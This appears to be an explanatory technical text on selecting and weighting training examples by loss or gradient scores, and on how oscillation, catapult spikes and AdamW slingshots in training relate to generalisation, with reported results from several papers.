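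With cross-entropy, an example's gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇fₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₖ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. If the output gradients ∇fₖ are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the gradient's length is roughly proportional to ‖p − y‖. The EL2N score is the average of ‖p − y‖ over several runs, and it takes much less computation than the gradient's length. With ten classes, ‖p − y‖ is about 0.01 for a correct prediction made with 99% confidence, 0.71 for an even split between the right class and one wrong class, and 1.41 for a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence.

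Paul and colleagues computed EL2N scores a few passes into training, averaged them over ten runs, and retrained new networks on the highest-scoring images. Discarding the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce test accuracy, and discarding the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100 reduced it by at most about 1%. Scores from a single run worked less well.

The original paper also reported that GraNd worked on untrained networks. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that selecting data by these scores was no better than selecting it at random. A software bug had loaded the latest saved weights instead of the weights from step 0, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

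### Drawing large-gradient examples more often

Importance sampling keeps every example but draws those with large gradients more often. If SGD draws example i with probability pᵢ and multiplies its gradient by 1/(npᵢ), where n is the number of examples, the average step still equals the full-batch step. The noise is smallest when pᵢ is proportional to the length of example i's gradient.

In the one-weight model of images with sky, the 1% of images that contain sky have gradients of ±20 at w = 0, and the rest have gradients of zero. With one image per step, ordinary SGD has a gradient variance of 0.01 × 20² = 4. Importance sampling draws only images with sky and multiplies their gradients by 0.01, so every gradient is ±0.2 and the variance is 0.04. An outlier now appears at every step but moves the weight a hundredth as far. Importance sampling doesn't change the full-batch loss, so any effect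 on the finished model has to come from the lower noise.

Selective-Backprop favors high-loss examples and leaves out the multiplier, which changes the objective by making those examples count for more. In *LACS*, Choi (2026) compared it on CIFAR-10 with two methods that skip easy examples. InfoBatch randomly drops some low-loss images and gives the remaining ones more weight. LACS skips the images on which the network is most confident relative to the rest of the batch, without using their labels.

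| Method | Images in gradient computations | Extra images scored | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 2.50 million | 0 | 89.82% |
| InfoBatch | 2.03 million | 0 | 89.75% |
| LACS | 1.78 million | 2.50 million | 89.77% |
| Selective-Backprop | 1.80 million | 2.45 million | 89.55% |

The accuracies are averages of three runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs. Leaving out the images that LACS skipped, all of which the network had classified correctly, changed the gradient by only 0.4% to 3.6% at the points Choi examined. LACS did fewer gradient computations than full training but took longer in real time because it ran every image through the network an extra time to score it.

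### Rare examples and wrong labels score alike

EL2N depends only on the prediction and the label. Suppose a network is 99% sure that each of two images labeled "cat" shows a frog. One is a mislabeled frog, and the other is a cat on grass. Both score about 1.4, although the network should learn from the second and ignore the first. The highest-scoring images in Paul and colleagues' ranking included mislabeled ones as well as ones with unusual backgrounds or odd angles.

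To see whether these images help, they trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which part of the ranking that 40% came from. Accuracy rose as they moved toward harder images, but the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring ones, or 1% of the dataset. When they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best selection left out more of the highest-scoring images. The benefit was smaller when they kept more of the data.

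Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested both ends of the ranking over a wider range. With clean labels, they could drop about 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST with little loss of accuracy, but at those levels EL2N beat random selection by only about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on MNIST. When they kept only a tiny part of the data, selecting examples at random worked better than keeping the highest-scoring ones, probably because the hardest examples alone don't represent the whole dataset.

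They then replaced 30% of the training labels with random ones. Dropping the lowest-scoring images first now made accuracy collapse, because the wrongly labeled images were dropped last. Dropping the highest-scoring images first raised accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this worked about as well as using a ranking made from the list of wrong labels. Random label errors are easier to detect than most real ones, so these results probably overstate how well the method works on ordinary data.

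Removing the hardest examples can also remove useful information. Feldman showed theoretically that memorizing the only example of a rare type can improve accuracy on new data. Feldman and Zhang later found that image classifiers lost accuracy when trained without the examples they would otherwise have memorized. On CIFAR-100, a measure of memorization didn't correlate with EL2N, so a high EL2N score doesn't identify these valuable examples.

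*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies linear classifiers with abundant data and an accurate rule for judging how difficult each example is. When the amount of data to keep is fixed, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labels are nearly perfect and the easiest if the labels are poor. In the paper's simulations, a selected subset beat the full dataset only when data were plentiful and the labels were good.

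They use this theory to interpret results from language models. A 32-billion-weight model solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000 from which those examples came. But on the hardest AIME questions, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. These runs used different data sources, so the amount of data wasn't the only difference.

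Other recent results are also mixed. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports that removing easy sequences sometimes gave better DNA models than training on everything. In a theoretical model with noisy labels, *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) finds that accuracy improves if a first classifier discards the examples it gets wrong and a second one trains on the rest. Selection methods also differ in which examples they treat as hard. According to *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025), one method designed to select difficult examples mostly chose easy ones. On language tasks, its choices overlapped with those of another such method about as much as random choices would.

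### Selecting tokens in language models

A second model can help distinguish hard but learnable examples from noise. Rho-1, which Lin and co-authors introduced in 2024, does this for individual tokens. As *ssToken* (2025) explains, it first trains a reference model on high-quality text and then scores each token by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

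If a token has a loss of 6 under both the current model and the reference model, its excess loss is 0. It may be a typo or unpredictable, so training skips it. If the loss is 6 under the current model but 2 under the reference model, the token is learnable and its excess loss is 4, so training prioritizes it. Ranking by loss alone would treat the two tokens the same. *ssToken* reports that methods of this kind improve substantially on training with all tokens. The reference model has to be good, though, because valid text that neither model has learned will look like noise.

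*ESLM* (2025) selects tokens by their loss or by the uncertainty of the model's prediction, without a reference model. When each version kept the top 80% of tokens, the loss version favored technical words such as "alkanes". The uncertainty version also kept common words and punctuation where the next token was hard to predict. Some of these may be conflicts that more training can't fully resolve, like the one after a colon in GPT-2's training data.

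*Forgetting* (2025) scores tokens by how much the model's confidence in them has improved. It got its best fine-tuning results by treating the top 70% to 80% of tokens as useful. Using only the tokens with positive scores hurt performance, so a low score doesn't reliably mean a token is harmful.

### Filtering by loss at every step

Pruning usually relies on scores from an earlier training run. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead filter examples during training, using their current losses. Each step works as follows:

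1. Draw k examples at random and compute their losses.
2. Keep the fraction q with the lowest losses.
3. Pick one of these at random and take an ordinary SGD step on it.

With q = 1, this is ordinary SGD. With q = 1/k, it always uses the example with the lowest loss. This is very cautious but slow, because an example the model has nearly solved has almost no gradient.

The main theorem assumes that the loss on each clean example is convex and that all clean examples reach zero loss at the same weights. If s examples in the dataset are corrupted, it requires

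s < qk and s < (1 − q)k

The first condition ensures that some clean examples always pass the filter. The second ensures that some clean examples always lie at or above the cutoff, so any corrupted example that passes has a loss no larger than theirs. This limits the size of its gradient. If the learning rate is also small enough and the clean data provide enough curvature, the weights approach the clean solution at a steady rate on average.

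The counting conditions alone would allow almost half of the sample to be corrupted, but the curvature condition is stricter. Suppose that every step screens the whole dataset, that a share β of it is corrupted, and that no example's curvature exceeds L. The theorem then requires

(q − β)μ > βL√((1 − β)/(1 − q − β))

where μ is the smallest curvature, in any direction, of the average loss over a sufficiently large set of clean examples. In the best case, μ = L, the guarantee covers up to 20% corruption, at q = 0.6. If μ is a tenth of L, it covers only about 3.5%.

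If k is too small for these conditions, a second theorem guarantees convergence only to within some distance of the clean solution. That distance depends on how often a corrupted example passes the filter. If every corrupted loss is higher than every clean one, the probability of using a corrupted example is at most e^(−2k(1 − β − q)²). With 10% corruption, q = 0.5 and k = 20, this bound is about 0.2%.

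In experiments, the method tolerated more corruption than the theorem covers. Haddock and colleagues fitted curves and linear classifiers to 200 points with up to 40% of the data corrupted. The best q was usually close to the share of clean data. With 10% corruption, the filtered method recovered a cubic curve almost exactly, while the corrupted points visibly pulled ordinary SGD's curve toward them.

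They did not test neural networks, where opposing signals would violate the assumption that all clean examples can reach zero loss together. In the one-weight sky model at w = 0, every image with sky has a loss of 0.5 and the others are at their lowest loss. A filter with q = 0.99 would therefore reject every image with sky. The sharpness of the remaining data would fall from 4.99 to 1, which would make training more stable, but the model would learn nothing from correctly labeled images of planes against a blue sky.

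### Does oscillation improve what a network learns?

Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that oscillation is a useful regularizer that discourages solutions that fit the training data but work poorly on new data. This would fit their finding that a network's response to a strong feature such as sky keeps growing under near-gradient flow but shrinks during oscillation.

Self-stabilization explains why this could happen. In the one-weight model, the curvature on images with sky is a², and if the sensitivity a can also change, swings of w to either side of zero push a down. Once gradient flow has settled at w = 0, nothing pushes a down. In the images, the group that a swing harms has the larger gradient, and that gradient pushes the network to rely less on the sky.

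Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that this could explain why gradient flow often generalizes worse, if features like sky are easy to learn but less reliable on new images. They didn't test whether the shrinking response improved test accuracy. Oscillation can also have the opposite effect. Kwag and colleagues found that training at the edge of stability made a network memorize wrong labels sooner.

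Methods that reduce movement along the sharp directions don't necessarily lower test accuracy. In *BSFA*, shrinking the dominant part of each update and enlarging the rest matched the accuracy of well-tuned SGD in fewer passes through the data. This is evidence of faster training but not of a better final model, and because both parts of the update changed, the effect of less oscillation is hard to isolate. Removing the dominant part entirely lowered test accuracy in Zakarin and Singh's experiments, but it also made training unstable.

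Averaging the weights removes most of the swings without changing the training path, and it often improves accuracy. A network may therefore benefit from large steps during training and still do better once the remaining oscillation is gone.

### Do loss spikes help?

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, argue that loss spikes can improve a network's performance on new data. They showed that many spikes in SGD are catapults, which start when the learning rate is too high for the current batch. In one experiment, the learning rate exceeded the stability limit for only one training example, and the loss spiked only when SGD drew that example. In three networks trained on 128 CIFAR-10 images, the learning rate exceeded the batch's stability limit in 95% to 97% of the steps where the training loss rose.

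They then trained a two-layer network on a synthetic task with different batch sizes. Smaller batches caused more catapults and gave a lower test loss:

| Batch size | Test loss | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Feature alignment measures how closely the input directions that most affect the network's output match those that most affect the true function, with 1 as a perfect match. Zhu and colleagues propose that catapults improve predictions by improving this alignment.

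Batch size changes the noise as well as the number of spikes, so the table alone can't establish this. Zhu and colleagues also triggered several catapults in full-batch training by repeatedly raising the learning rate, and test performance improved as the number of catapults increased. In another experiment, they used a learning rate 20 times smaller, and batch size had little effect on test performance. But both experiments also changed the size of the steps, and large steps could help in ways that don't involve spikes. The benefit was also weaker when the true function depended on every input direction, leaving no irrelevant directions to ignore.

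### Slingshots and late generalization

Adaptive optimizers can produce a different kind of spike, which Thilak and co-authors called a *slingshot* in 2022. Long after the network has fitted its training data, the training loss jumps, the weights suddenly grow, and performance on new data often improves.

Slingshots are easiest to explain for a small network that learns the parity of three bits out of 40 with AdamW and the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example the network classifies by a wide enough margin. Once it fits all the training data, the gradient is zero. AdamW's running average m then fades quickly and v more slowly, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Eventually, some examples fall inside the margin and produce a gradient g. Since m and v are close to zero by then, the step for each weight has size

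η · 0.1|g| / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2η

however small g is. All the weights that receive a gradient therefore make an unusually large move at once. The examples that trigger it need not be unusual in themselves, but for that step they supply the whole gradient.

Across 100 runs with cross-entropy, the median change in the logarithm of the test loss was −0.44 during a slingshot and −0.04 over equally long periods without one. Jumps of the same size in random directions gave −0.37, which was not statistically significantly different from real slingshots. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving far from a solution that memorizes the data, regardless of direction. Resetting AdamW's averages before each slingshot made the spikes much smaller, but the final test loss was higher in the run examined.
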